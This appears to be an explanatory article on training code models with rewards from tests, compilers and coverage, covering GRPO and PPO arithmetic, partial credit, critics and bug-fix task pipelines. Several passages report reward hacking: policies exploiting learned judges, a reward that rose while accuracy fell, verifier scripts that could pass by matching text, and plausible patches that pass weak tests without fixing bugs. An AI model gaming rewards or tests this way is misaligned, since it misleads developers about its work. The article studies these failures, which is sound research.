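# Rewards from running code: how test results and coverage are used to train code and security models

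## How reinforcement learning fine-tunes a code model

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to write by imitating existing text and code. For a model that writes programs, repairs bugs or produces tests, the reward can come from running the output to check whether a program compiles and whether its tests pass. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply reinforcement learning to software, and found that rewards from execution dominate.

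The policy is the language model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing its next output. It writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the reward is the number it receives. The advantage is how much better a rollout scored than the others it is compared with. Training uses the advantage because a reward of 1 carries little information if every attempt earns 1.

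The verifier is whatever decides the reward. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, the verifier for competition programming is a compiler with a fixed set of test cases. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program, rather than a person or a learned model, computes the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, introduced the name. The recipe kept the objective that developers already used for training on human preferences but replaced the learned reward model with a checking function.

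Code suits reinforcement learning because a machine can run it and check the result cheaply, many thousands of times, without relying on anyone's opinion. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on such training runs, says that preference training teaches a model taste using a learned judge, while training on code teaches it judgment using a program. However, code can pass every test and still be insecure, slow or unreadable.

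### One update, step by step

Much of the work on code uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO's central idea is to compare several rollouts of the same task.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The policy writes eight programs. The verifier runs each program on the same tests and gives a reward of 1 if the program passes them all and 0 otherwise. Two programs crash, three don't sort the list, one returns the average instead of the median, and two pass.

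If two of the eight programs pass, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives each passing program an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing program 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which measures how much they vary. For pass/fail rewards with k passes among G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, here √(2 × 6)/8 ≈ 0.433. The advantages become about +1.73 for each passing program and −0.58 for each failing one, and they still sum to zero across the group.

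The training algorithm assigns each program's advantage to every token in it, then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of passing programs more probable and those of failing programs less probable. The adjustment doesn't distinguish correct code from mistakes within a program, so if a program fails only because it omits a sort, its correct return statement also becomes less probable.

Clipping keeps each update small. The algorithm takes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and, once that ratio leaves a band around 1, stops pushing it further in that direction. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an example with the common band of 0.8 to 1.2, in which a token that started at probability 0.01 is reinforced only until its probability reaches 0.012. After the update, the policy writes a new set of programs and the cycle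 repeats.

The same arithmetic gives quite different advantages when more or fewer of the eight programs pass:

| Programs passing, of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
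| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for pass/fail rewards the standard deviation also sets the strength of the whole update on a task. Leaving aside clipping and other refinements, they show that the first GRPO step is the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favors the passing programs and the average direction that favors the failing ones. The standard deviation is largest when half the programs pass, so the model learns most from those tasks.

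Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. They also object to GRPO's division by answer length, which spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer over its many tokens and so lets wrong answers grow longer. Several code projects have followed them in dropping the division by the standard deviation. *Beyond Binary* (2026), on code generation, only subtracts the mean. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write fast routines for AMD graphics chips, does the same because in many of its early groups every answer failed or earned nearly the same partial score, and dividing by a deviation close to zero would have magnified trivial differences.

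The division may still help with hard tasks. In a simulation of 6,000 tasks, Bay and Yearick found that the average success rate on the hardest quarter was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Each simulated task used a single adjustable number in place of a language model, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

### When all eight pass or all eight fail

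If all eight median programs pass, the mean reward is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight fail, because every reward and the mean are then 0. The standard deviation is 0 in both cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The test results therefore provide no signal for updating the model. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026), which trains a model to write test suites in groups of eight, notes that a penalty for drifting from the starting model, if the trainer uses one, can still change the weights.

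Such groups are common. If the policy solves a task with probability p, the probability that all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is about 10% for a task it solves 25% of the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no training signal. Groups of 64 reduced this to 17%. No group size would help with the 11% of problems that the model had solved either never or always in 64 recorded attempts.

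Groups where every attempt passes mostly waste computing, since the model already has the skill. Groups where every attempt fails are the more serious limit, because this kind of reinforcement learning strengthens successes that the policy already sometimes produces. *ModHarness-RL* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, won none of its training games in a text-based household simulator, so every group had zero advantage and provided no training signal. A code model that never fixes a certain kind of bug likewise gets no training signal from its attempts at that bug.

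*DAPO* discards groups whose attempts all pass or all fail, and samples more tasks until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. In its experiments, adding this step after its other changes raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) accepts that the filter steadies training but proves that, on hard tasks, it amplifies the penalty on wrong answers and leaves the encouragement for rare right answers almost unchanged, so the policy learns what to avoid faster than it learns what works.

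A task can also stop providing a training signal after the policy has solved it. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) observed this on arithmetic puzzles in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. Their model lost solutions it had found earlier and stopped producing correct attempts to learn from. The share of training puzzles with any nonzero advantage dropped to zero, and accuracy on new puzzles stalled at 31.8%. Mixing stored successes back into training raised that accuracy to 58.6%.

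### PPO and the penalty for drifting

The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares a program's reward with a predicted reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed it at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Their paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, also introduced clipping. PPO usually trains a second network alongside the policy, called the value model, which predicts how much reward to expect from a given point onward. The advantage is roughly the reward minus that prediction. If the value model predicted 0.3 on the median task, a passing program would have an advantage of +0.7 and a failing one −0.3, without needing seven other attempts for comparison. The policy can therefore learn from a single failed attempt, at least until the value model has learned to predict the failure.

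*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value model. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well on text, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, while the value model must be accurate at every token. Without a value model, GRPO needs more attempts per question, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 while *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. Verifiable rewards work with either GRPO or PPO, and *Tulu 3* used PPO.

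Both methods can include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Clipping limits each update, but small changes can still build up over thousands of updates, and the penalty restrains this drift. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference, and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy's probabilities have moved from it. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty at each token is roughly a weight β times the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's. If the reference gave a token probability 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.4, the logarithm is 0.69, and a β of 0.01 makes the penalty about 0.007.

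The KL penalty comes from training on learned reward models. These models are reliable only on text similar to their training data, so a policy that moves far enough from its starting point will find outputs that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues reason that a rule-based verifier doesn't have this limitation, so they remove the penalty and save the memory that the frozen reference model would take. *DAPO* also removes it, on the grounds that learning to reason at length requires moving far from the starting point anyway. *DeepSeek-R1* keeps a very light penalty (β = 0.001) and replaces the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

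The case for removing the KL penalty is weaker for code than for mathematics, because it assumes that the verifier correctly judges whatever the policy produces. *DAPO* nearly meets that assumption, since it rewrote its training problems so that every answer is an integer. A test suite, however, checks a program's behavior at only a few points. Some code projects have kept the penalty for other reasons. *WebGen-R1* (2026), which trains models to build websites, kept it to protect the syntax of the generated code, and *CodeScaler* (2026) kept it because it steadied training on a learned reward model.

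On mathematics problems, Shen and colleagues found that training without the penalty collapsed at high learning rates, but adding it did not reliably prevent the collapse. The penalty reduced both forgetting and learning. It worked better on short programming tasks, where the starting model could already solve nearly every task it would ever solve within 64 attempts, and the penalty preserved most of that range. This fits how the penalty works, since it keeps the policy near abilities the reference model already has and cannot protect skills acquired later.

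### Where the reward comes from

Masud and colleagues sort the rewards used for software into three families. The first comes from tools such as compilers, test suites, analyzers, and tools that measure coverage, meaning which parts of a program a test executes. These checks are deterministic in principle and do not depend on any model. But their rewards can be sparse and take a lot of computation to produce, especially when a model works through a long repair in a large codebase and gets a single pass or fail at the end.

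The second family scores similarity to a reference answer, such as the developers' own repair. It does not require running the code, so it is useful for fragments that cannot run and for security flaws that have no working test. But similarity does not reliably show whether code behaves correctly. In the median task, for example, a reference solution might average the two middle numbers of an even-length list. A copy that differs only in using whole-number division would score almost perfectly, yet return 1 for the list 1, 2, where the median is 1.5. A correct one-line call to a statistics library would score badly.

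The third family consists of learned judges, which are models trained to predict what people prefer or to rate the steps of a solution. They can assess readability and other qualities that no tool measures, but they can also be fooled. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided them for mathematics and code after its developers found that they led to reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward by exploiting the scorer without doing the task. It did use them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

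Many systems combine several types of reward. Masud and colleagues advise against adding the scores together, because a high similarity score can make up for failed tests. They prefer a gate, as in Posterior-GRPO, which counts a judge's opinion of the reasoning only if the code passes the tests.

### The goal and its proxy

All of these rewards are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. In the median task, the goal is a function that returns the right median for any list of numbers, and the proxy is passing the tests. Suppose every list in those tests has an odd length. One of the two passing programs correctly averages the two middle numbers when the length is even. The other always returns a single element from the middle of the sorted list, which is correct for 3, 1, 2 but wrong for 1, 2, 3, 4. Both receive +1.73, so the update reinforces the faulty program as strongly as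 the correct one. More attempts per group would not help, because both programs would still pass every test.

The faulty program is a false positive, a wrong program that the verifier accepts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls solutions that pass verification without being correct the "only failure mode" of verifiable rewards. That may be true, but the category is large, and these failures can go unnoticed during training because the reward looks good. Verma describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Detecting this requires a measurement that the reward does not use, such as held-out tests, which the trainer runs only to measure the result.

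## Rewards from compiling a program and passing its tests

A verifier can check a generated program with varying strictness. A compile reward is 1 if the compiler accepts the program and 0 otherwise. An all-or-nothing, or binary, reward is 1 only if the program passes every test. A fractional, or pass-rate, reward is the share of tests that the program passes.

Suppose a model writes three programs for a task with ten tests. All three compile, and they pass 0, 5 and 9 tests.

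| Tests passed, of 10 | Compile reward | All-or-nothing reward | Fractional reward | Advantage from the fractional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.09 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | +1.18 |

Every program here gets a compile reward of 1 and an all-or-nothing reward of 0. Equal rewards give zero advantages, so the model learns nothing from either. The fractional reward differs between the programs, but it gives 0.9 to a program that is still wrong and makes the model more likely to produce it.

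This push continues even after a correct program appears. If a fourth program passes all ten tests, the all-or-nothing reward gives it an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. With the fractional reward, the correct program gets +1.02 and the program that fails one test still gets +0.76. That may be reasonable if the failure comes from a small slip, but it is a mistake if the program's method is far too slow for large inputs, because no small edit will fix it. The fractional reward can't distinguish these cases, since the program passes nine tests in both.

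### Early designs, 2022 to 2024

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a reward rule that several later systems copied. A program gets −1.0 if it does not compile, −0.6 if it crashes when run, −0.3 if it runs but fails any test, and +1.0 if it passes them all. If the three example programs ran without crashing, each would get −0.3, because the reward depends on the kind of failure but not on how many tests fail. CodeRL then subtracts the reward of a baseline program, which the model writes by always choosing its most probable next token.

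CodeRL also trains a second, smaller model, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program will have. The critic makes a prediction at every token, and CodeRL weights each token's part of the update by the probability the critic gave to the actual outcome. If a program fails, the tokens where the critic gave that failure the highest probability get the largest penalty.

Le and colleagues tested the method on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, half of them for training. Their base model, CodeT5, had 770 million parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions, it solved 2.00% of the test problems with one program per problem, and reinforcement learning raised this to 2.20%. When they removed the critic and gave every token the same reward, the model solved 1.62%, fewer than before reinforcement learning. CodeRL's best published results, 2.69% with one program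 per problem and 20.98% with 1,000, also relied on a procedure that ran the example tests in each problem statement and rewrote programs based on the results. Without that procedure, it solved 17.78% with 1,000 programs per problem.

*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) kept CodeRL's four reward values for tasks with tests. For tasks without tests, the reward was +1 if the program compiled and −1 if it didn't. The paper's system, PPOCoder, trains with PPO and adds two scores for similarity to a reference solution. One is the share of the reference's grammatical units that also appear in the generated program. The other is the share of matching data-flow links, which record where each variable gets its value.

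PPOCoder most clearly improved how often generated code compiled. Shojaee and colleagues removed the last 25 tokens from Python functions and asked the model to restore them. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, while exact matches with the original code went from 42.61% to 42.63%. They take the steady similarity scores as evidence that the model had not learned to write trivial code that compiles. That inference is fair, but the experiment had no tests, so it doesn't show whether the additional completions that compiled were correct. On APPS, which has tests, PPOCoder solved 1.74% of problems when allowed one program per problem, compared with 1.71% for CodeRL.

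Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, tried to make the reward more precise. CodeRL learned from programs sampled in advance, whereas RLTF keeps generating new ones with the latest version of the model. It also adds two rewards to CodeRL's four values. The first is a penalty of −0.3, which applies to the tokens of a particular line if an error message points to it, or to the whole program after a timeout or runaway recursion. The second is a fractional reward of −0.3 + 1.3 × the share of tests passed, which would give the three example programs −0.3, 0.35 and 0.87.

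In the RLTF experiments on APPS, a model with supervised training alone solved 1.30% of problems when it generated one program per problem. Training with CodeRL's reward values raised this to 1.37%, adding the line penalties raised it to 1.41%, and adding the fractional reward raised it to 1.45%. Each step added two to four solved problems out of 5,000. The gain was clearer with 1,000 programs per problem, where the full method solved 19.92% and supervised training alone solved 17.80%. Liu and colleagues also tested the released CodeRL model without its rewriting procedure, and it solved 1.30%, the same as supervised training alone.

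Much existing code has no tests. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole and colleagues, 2023) replaces tests with a compiler and a second language model. Its method, RLCF, gives a reward of −1 to a program that does not compile and cuts the program off at the first error, so the code after it does not affect the update. If the program compiles, the second model, called a discriminator, compares it with a reference solution and predicts which of the two the model being trained wrote. The program scores higher the more it resembles the reference solution.

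RLCF needs both the compiler and the discriminator. The model produced nonsense that compiled when trained with the compiler alone, and programs that resembled the reference but contained obvious errors when trained with the discriminator alone. Jain and colleagues used tests to measure the results on simple Java problems. Training with both raised CodeT5's success rate from 4.17% to 6.32% with one attempt and from 9.27% to 16.49% with 100 attempts.

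### Learning to use test results over several turns

All of these methods score a program once. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to read test results and revise their programs. The model reads a competition problem and writes a program, which the trainer runs on a few public tests. If any test fails, the trainer adds the results and error messages to the conversation and asks for a new version. After three attempts, or earlier if the public tests pass, the trainer also runs the last program on private tests.

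The reward is +1 if that program passes every test and −1 if it fails any, with a penalty of 0.2 for each answer that contains no valid code. The public test results appear in the conversation, so without the private tests a model could pass by copying the expected outputs into its next program.

CodeContests is a collection of programming competition problems. With up to three attempts per problem, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 27.5% of the test problems before training and 40.1% after. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 10.5% to 16.0%. The best earlier system, AlphaCodium, had reached 29% with GPT-4 by submitting five programs chosen from 100 attempts.

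Most of this improvement came from using the feedback. When the larger model made three independent attempts without feedback, training raised its score only from 26.2% to 30.3%, and the smaller model's score fell from 11.8% to 9.7%. Before training, the models often repeated their previous program after seeing an error. When Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models test results from an unrelated problem, the models repaired far fewer programs. This is good evidence that training taught them to use the results, since a model that just wrote a different program each time would have done as well with unrelated results.

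### What replaced these methods in 2025 and 2026

The usual recipe is now simpler. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from unit tests as standard in the later training of code models, typically with an all-or-nothing reward. GRPO and similar methods work without a critic, and the starting models are much stronger. Many already reason at length before they write code. DeepCoder-14B, for example, started from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) called DeepCoder-14B the most powerful open coding model trained with verifiable rewards at the time.

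Recent papers add older ideas to this recipe. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO with CodeRL's four reward values. The model's average on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, rose from 18.1% to 24.1%. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) brought back the critic. Models that work on whole repositories, the subject of the next section, now also make repeated attempts using test results, as in RLEF.

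### Sparse rewards and credit assignment

A reward is sparse when most attempts earn the same score, as happens with the all-or-nothing reward on hard problems.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens were responsible for the score. It gets harder as programs get longer. Cao and He point out that a long repair may fail because of one branch condition or one missing import. The problem also arises with correct programs. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) gives the example of two different programs for Fibonacci numbers that both receive the full reward, even if one is better written.

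Researchers have tried partial credit, critics, step-level rewards and scores that count only after the tests pass. Each adds information to a single pass/fail result and introduces a new proxy.

### Partial credit

Partial credit reduces sparsity directly, and several recent projects, including Xiaomi's MiMo models, have used it. Li and colleagues tested whether it helps when nothing else changes by training three models on 3,521 programming problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and comparing all-or-nothing with fractional rewards. One comparison used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the share of 403 test problems that each model solved.

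| Model and method | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: fractional | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

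The fractional reward made no reliable difference when the model had one attempt at each problem, and gave slightly worse results in every comparison when it had 16. In the first comparison, the model trained with the fractional reward learned faster early on, but the lead disappeared. For 97% of the training problems, either both versions of the model could solve the problem or neither could. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did starting with the fractional reward and switching later.

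The fractional reward provided more information, as intended. Among the groups that produced any update, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. But the updates did little to move the model toward correct solutions. Li and colleagues applied one GRPO update for each of 392 tasks on which every attempt had failed at least one test, and found that a known correct solution became hardly more probable.

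One example problem asks for a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo a fixed number. A program that multiplies everything into one enormous number and then divides passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. Another program takes a more promising approach but passes fewer tests because of a logic error. A reward based on the fraction of tests passed is therefore higher for the first program, even though its approach can't lead to a full solution.

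To see how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that a small fix could correct and those with a deeper fault. In 116 of the 318 tasks that had both types, the best program with a deeper fault passed more tests than the best fixable one. The count is probably somewhat too high, because DeepSeek-R1 compared each program with a single correct solution and classed programs with a different core algorithm as deeply faulty, although a different algorithm can also be right.

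These results suggest that the number of passed tests is a poor proxy for how close a program is to being correct, at least in GRPO-style training of models with up to 7 billion parameters. RLTF's small gain from partial credit does not contradict this, because RLTF added partial credit to other rewards and used a much weaker model.

### Critics

A critic can distinguish between programs, or parts of a program, that have the same test result, but it uses a learned prediction as a proxy for that result, and the prediction can be wrong. Le and colleagues report that a critic built on a small GPT-2 model predicted the outcome correctly for over 75% of generated programs.

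Cao and He limit the damage from a bad critic by checking it against the tests. Their coder and critic learn from the same programs. For each program the critic writes a short diagnosis and then estimates the probability that the program passes. The advantage becomes

A + α × ρ × S,

where A is the usual advantage from the tests, S is the critic's score standardized in the same way, and α is 0.5. The factor ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results within the group. If the critic ranks passing programs above failing ones, ρ is high and its opinion counts. If its ranking is unrelated to the results, ρ is close to zero and the update depends on the tests alone.

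On Qwen3-8B, adding the critic raised the average over six programming benchmarks from 44.9% with ordinary GRPO to 48.3%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, the score rose from 14.6% to 18.3%. During training, the GRPO version had 16 attempts per problem and the version with the critic had eight, so extra attempts don't explain the gains.

Cao and He attribute the gain to better credit assignment, but their formula does not assign credit within a program, because all the program's tokens still share a single number, S. In training, the critic adds a ranking among programs with the same result. The formula also cannot help when every program in a group fails, because the test results then do not vary and nothing can correlate with them. Cao and He also keep a small KL penalty to guard against the critic's errors.

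### Step-level rewards

Step-level rewards, also called process rewards, score individual lines or stages of an answer. RLTF's line penalties are an early form. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) trains a model to score each line. It creates that model's training examples by altering and rewriting existing code and checking the results with a compiler and tests.

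*BoT-GRPO* (2026) applies line-level penalties to code for web pages, based on compiler messages, a style checker, and a language model acting as a judge. The penalties also apply to the surrounding code, weakening with distance. The evaluation used a different judge from the one in the reward, which is a sensible precaution because a policy can learn to match a particular judge's preferences.

These methods attribute a program's failure to a specific line, but which line is at fault is often less certain than the failure itself. Jain and colleagues describe a Java program that calls a method its object does not have. The compiler flags the call, but the real mistake may be an earlier line that gave the object the wrong type. A style checker's output is another imperfect proxy for correctness, since code can follow all the checker's rules and still do the wrong thing.

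### Scores that count only after the tests pass

The last remedy rewards good reasoning only when the program passes every test. Fan and colleagues, whose method first appeared as Posterior-GRPO, train a model to judge the reasoning that comes before a program. They have a language model write improved and damaged versions of a piece of reasoning, then train the judge to prefer the better one. During reinforcement learning, a program that passes every test receives a reward of 1 plus the judge's score, which lies between 0 and 1. A separate reward covers the format of the answer.

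A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.4% over several benchmarks before training, 54.9% after ordinary GRPO, and 58.5% after GRPO with a judge's score added only when the program worked. When Fan and colleagues added the judge's score whether or not the program worked, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while performance on programming problems stalled. Weighting the score by the share of tests passed also did worse than adding it only for working programs.

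Unlike partial credit, this method helps when every program in a group passes, because the judge's score still separates them and the group can produce an update. It adds nothing when every program fails. The method also introduces a new proxy, the judge's assessment of reasoning, which is weak. On 219 human-checked pairs, the judge picked the better reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is surprising that such a weak judge helped, and the strict condition probably explains why its mistakes did little harm.

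### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual evidence is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes every test. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k with a large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

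Pass@1 and pass@16 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two tasks 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@16 is about 81%. If training raises its success rate to 60% on one task and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 30% but pass@16 falls to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* made this comparison for CodeR1-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three programming benchmarks and for DeepCoder-14B on LiveCodeBench. The trends matched its findings in mathematics, where trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but their starting models solved as many or more with many attempts. The paper treats success within many attempts as real ability because a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. That holds only if the tests are thorough, since a model given hundreds of attempts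 has many chances to get a wrong program past a weak test suite.

RLEF shows a milder version of the same pattern. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 12.6 points with three attempts, but by only 4.2 points, from 50.3% to 54.5%, with ten programs submitted from 100 attempts. Gehring and colleagues suggest that training had made the model's programs less varied.

Two studies compare reinforcement learning with other training methods rather than with the starting model. *LUMOS* (2026) found that verifiable rewards and supervised fine-tuning did about equally well with one attempt per problem on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Supervised fine-tuning did better as the number of attempts grew, and it led in most settings on a similar benchmark, MBPP. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared test rewards with rewards for the model's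 own confidence. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO with real tests solved 17.9% of problems with one attempt and 30.8% with eight, while the better of the two leading confidence methods solved 14.7% and 26.9%. The lead did not shrink with more attempts, so the tests did more than make the model more confident in its usual answers.

Some older results also suggest that training adds new ability. RLCF's gain on CodeT5 was much larger with 100 attempts than with one, and RLTF's was larger with 1,000. But those models often wrote code that did not compile, so they had more basic skills left to learn than a current model does. The stronger argument comes from RLEF, whose models gained almost nothing from test results before training and a great deal afterward. Using feedback looks like a new skill, even though the models could already have solved many of the same problems with enough independent attempts.

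The dispute is still open. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) examines when the starting model's apparent overtaking of the trained model is statistically real. It cites two papers with contrasting claims in their titles: that prolonged training "expands reasoning boundaries" (*ProRL*, 2025), and that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k (a 2026 paper). Part of the disagreement is about what counts as ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two, then for someone limited to ten attempts, the model has learned to solve the problem. A test with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly show a new ability too, but a test with a hundred million attempts would show only better reliability.

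## Test suites as rewards for repairing bugs in real software

A competition problem comes with a full statement of the task and tests written to judge solutions, whereas a bug in real software comes with a short report and a large body of existing code. The model must find the fault before it can fix it, so it usually works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps before submitting a patch (a set of edits to the source code). To train models on this work, researchers build tasks and verifiers from the history of public software projects.

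### Turning a merged change into a training task

A developer who fixes a bug on GitHub, a site where developers share code, usually proposes the change in a pull request. The pull request often links to an issue, where someone described the problem, and often adds tests for the repaired behavior. A training task can use the issue as its description, the code change as the reference fix, and the tests as the verifier. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team and Zhejiang University, automates turning pull requests into such tasks.

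Suppose a project's median function gives wrong answers for lists of even length. A developer's pull request makes the function average the two middle numbers and adds a test that the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5. A language model splits the pull request into a fix patch with the change to the function and a test patch with the new test. The pipeline then restores the project to its state before the fix and applies only the test patch. It discards pull requests that have no tests.

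Next, an agent installs whatever the project needs and writes a script that reports success or failure. The script can run the developers' tests, or new tests that the agent writes if the originals are hard to run on their own. The pipeline accepts the script only if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. Otherwise the agent sees the result and tries again. On held-out pull requests, retrying raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

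A script could meet this condition without running the project, by searching the source files for the text of the fix. A language model therefore inspects each script and rejects those that only match text. When Chen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark of 320 pull requests, its scripts distinguished the two versions in 85.0% of cases and also passed the inspection in 77.8%. The gap was narrower for the smaller model the team trained for this job, at 82.5% and 78.4%.

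The pipeline started from 33.3 million pull requests and produced 807,693 tasks from 52,960 projects. About a quarter of the tasks are in Python. Chen and colleagues removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the starting model, then used the result of each remaining task's script as an all-or-nothing reward. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software issues in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%. This probably overstates the gain somewhat, because 42.0% is the highest point on the training curve, not the score at a stopping point chosen in advance.

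### What the before-and-after check leaves open

The check runs the verifier on only two versions of the program, the one with the original bug and the one with the developers' fix. It shows that the verifier runs, rejects the first and accepts the second, but not that it will correctly judge the patches a model submits during training. In the median example, a patch could average the two middle numbers without sorting the list first and still pass, because the test's list of 1, 2, 3, 4 is already sorted.

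The check also doesn't compare the tests with the task description. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later Qwen Team paper that uses the same pipeline, gives examples of descriptions that refer to private Slack discussions and tests that expect a spelling mistake from the reference fix. A model has no fair way to pass such tests, so the verifier produces false negatives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge ambiguous descriptions and mismatched tests in their data. They built an agent to judge task quality, and it reached 78.7% accuracy on human-labeled examples.

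Some tests also give different results from one run to the next. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a stricter version of the check for tasks with a reference fix. Fail-to-pass tests must fail before the fix and pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests must pass both before and after, to confirm that the fix did not break behavior that already worked. Both kinds must give the same results in eight reruns. This removes unstable rewards but does not detect tests that cover too little.

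### Plausible patches and correct patches

Research on program repair distinguishes a plausible patch, which passes the available tests, from a correct patch, which fixes the bug. A plausible but incorrect patch is a false positive. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) made the distinction prominent well before language models wrote patches.

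Qi and colleagues examined three systems that searched for patches by editing a program and running its tests. GenProg used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and recombines the most successful candidates. RSRepair searched at random, and AE searched systematically while trying to skip equivalent patches. Earlier papers reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues reran the published patches, checked whether their test outputs were correct, and then analyzed whether the patches that passed this check fixed their bugs.

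| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches equivalent to removing functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only two of the 105 bugs. Most of its patches weren't even plausible, because the software that ran the tests was faulty. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error and ignored its output. For the PHP language, the test script was a PHP program that ran on the patched version of PHP, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

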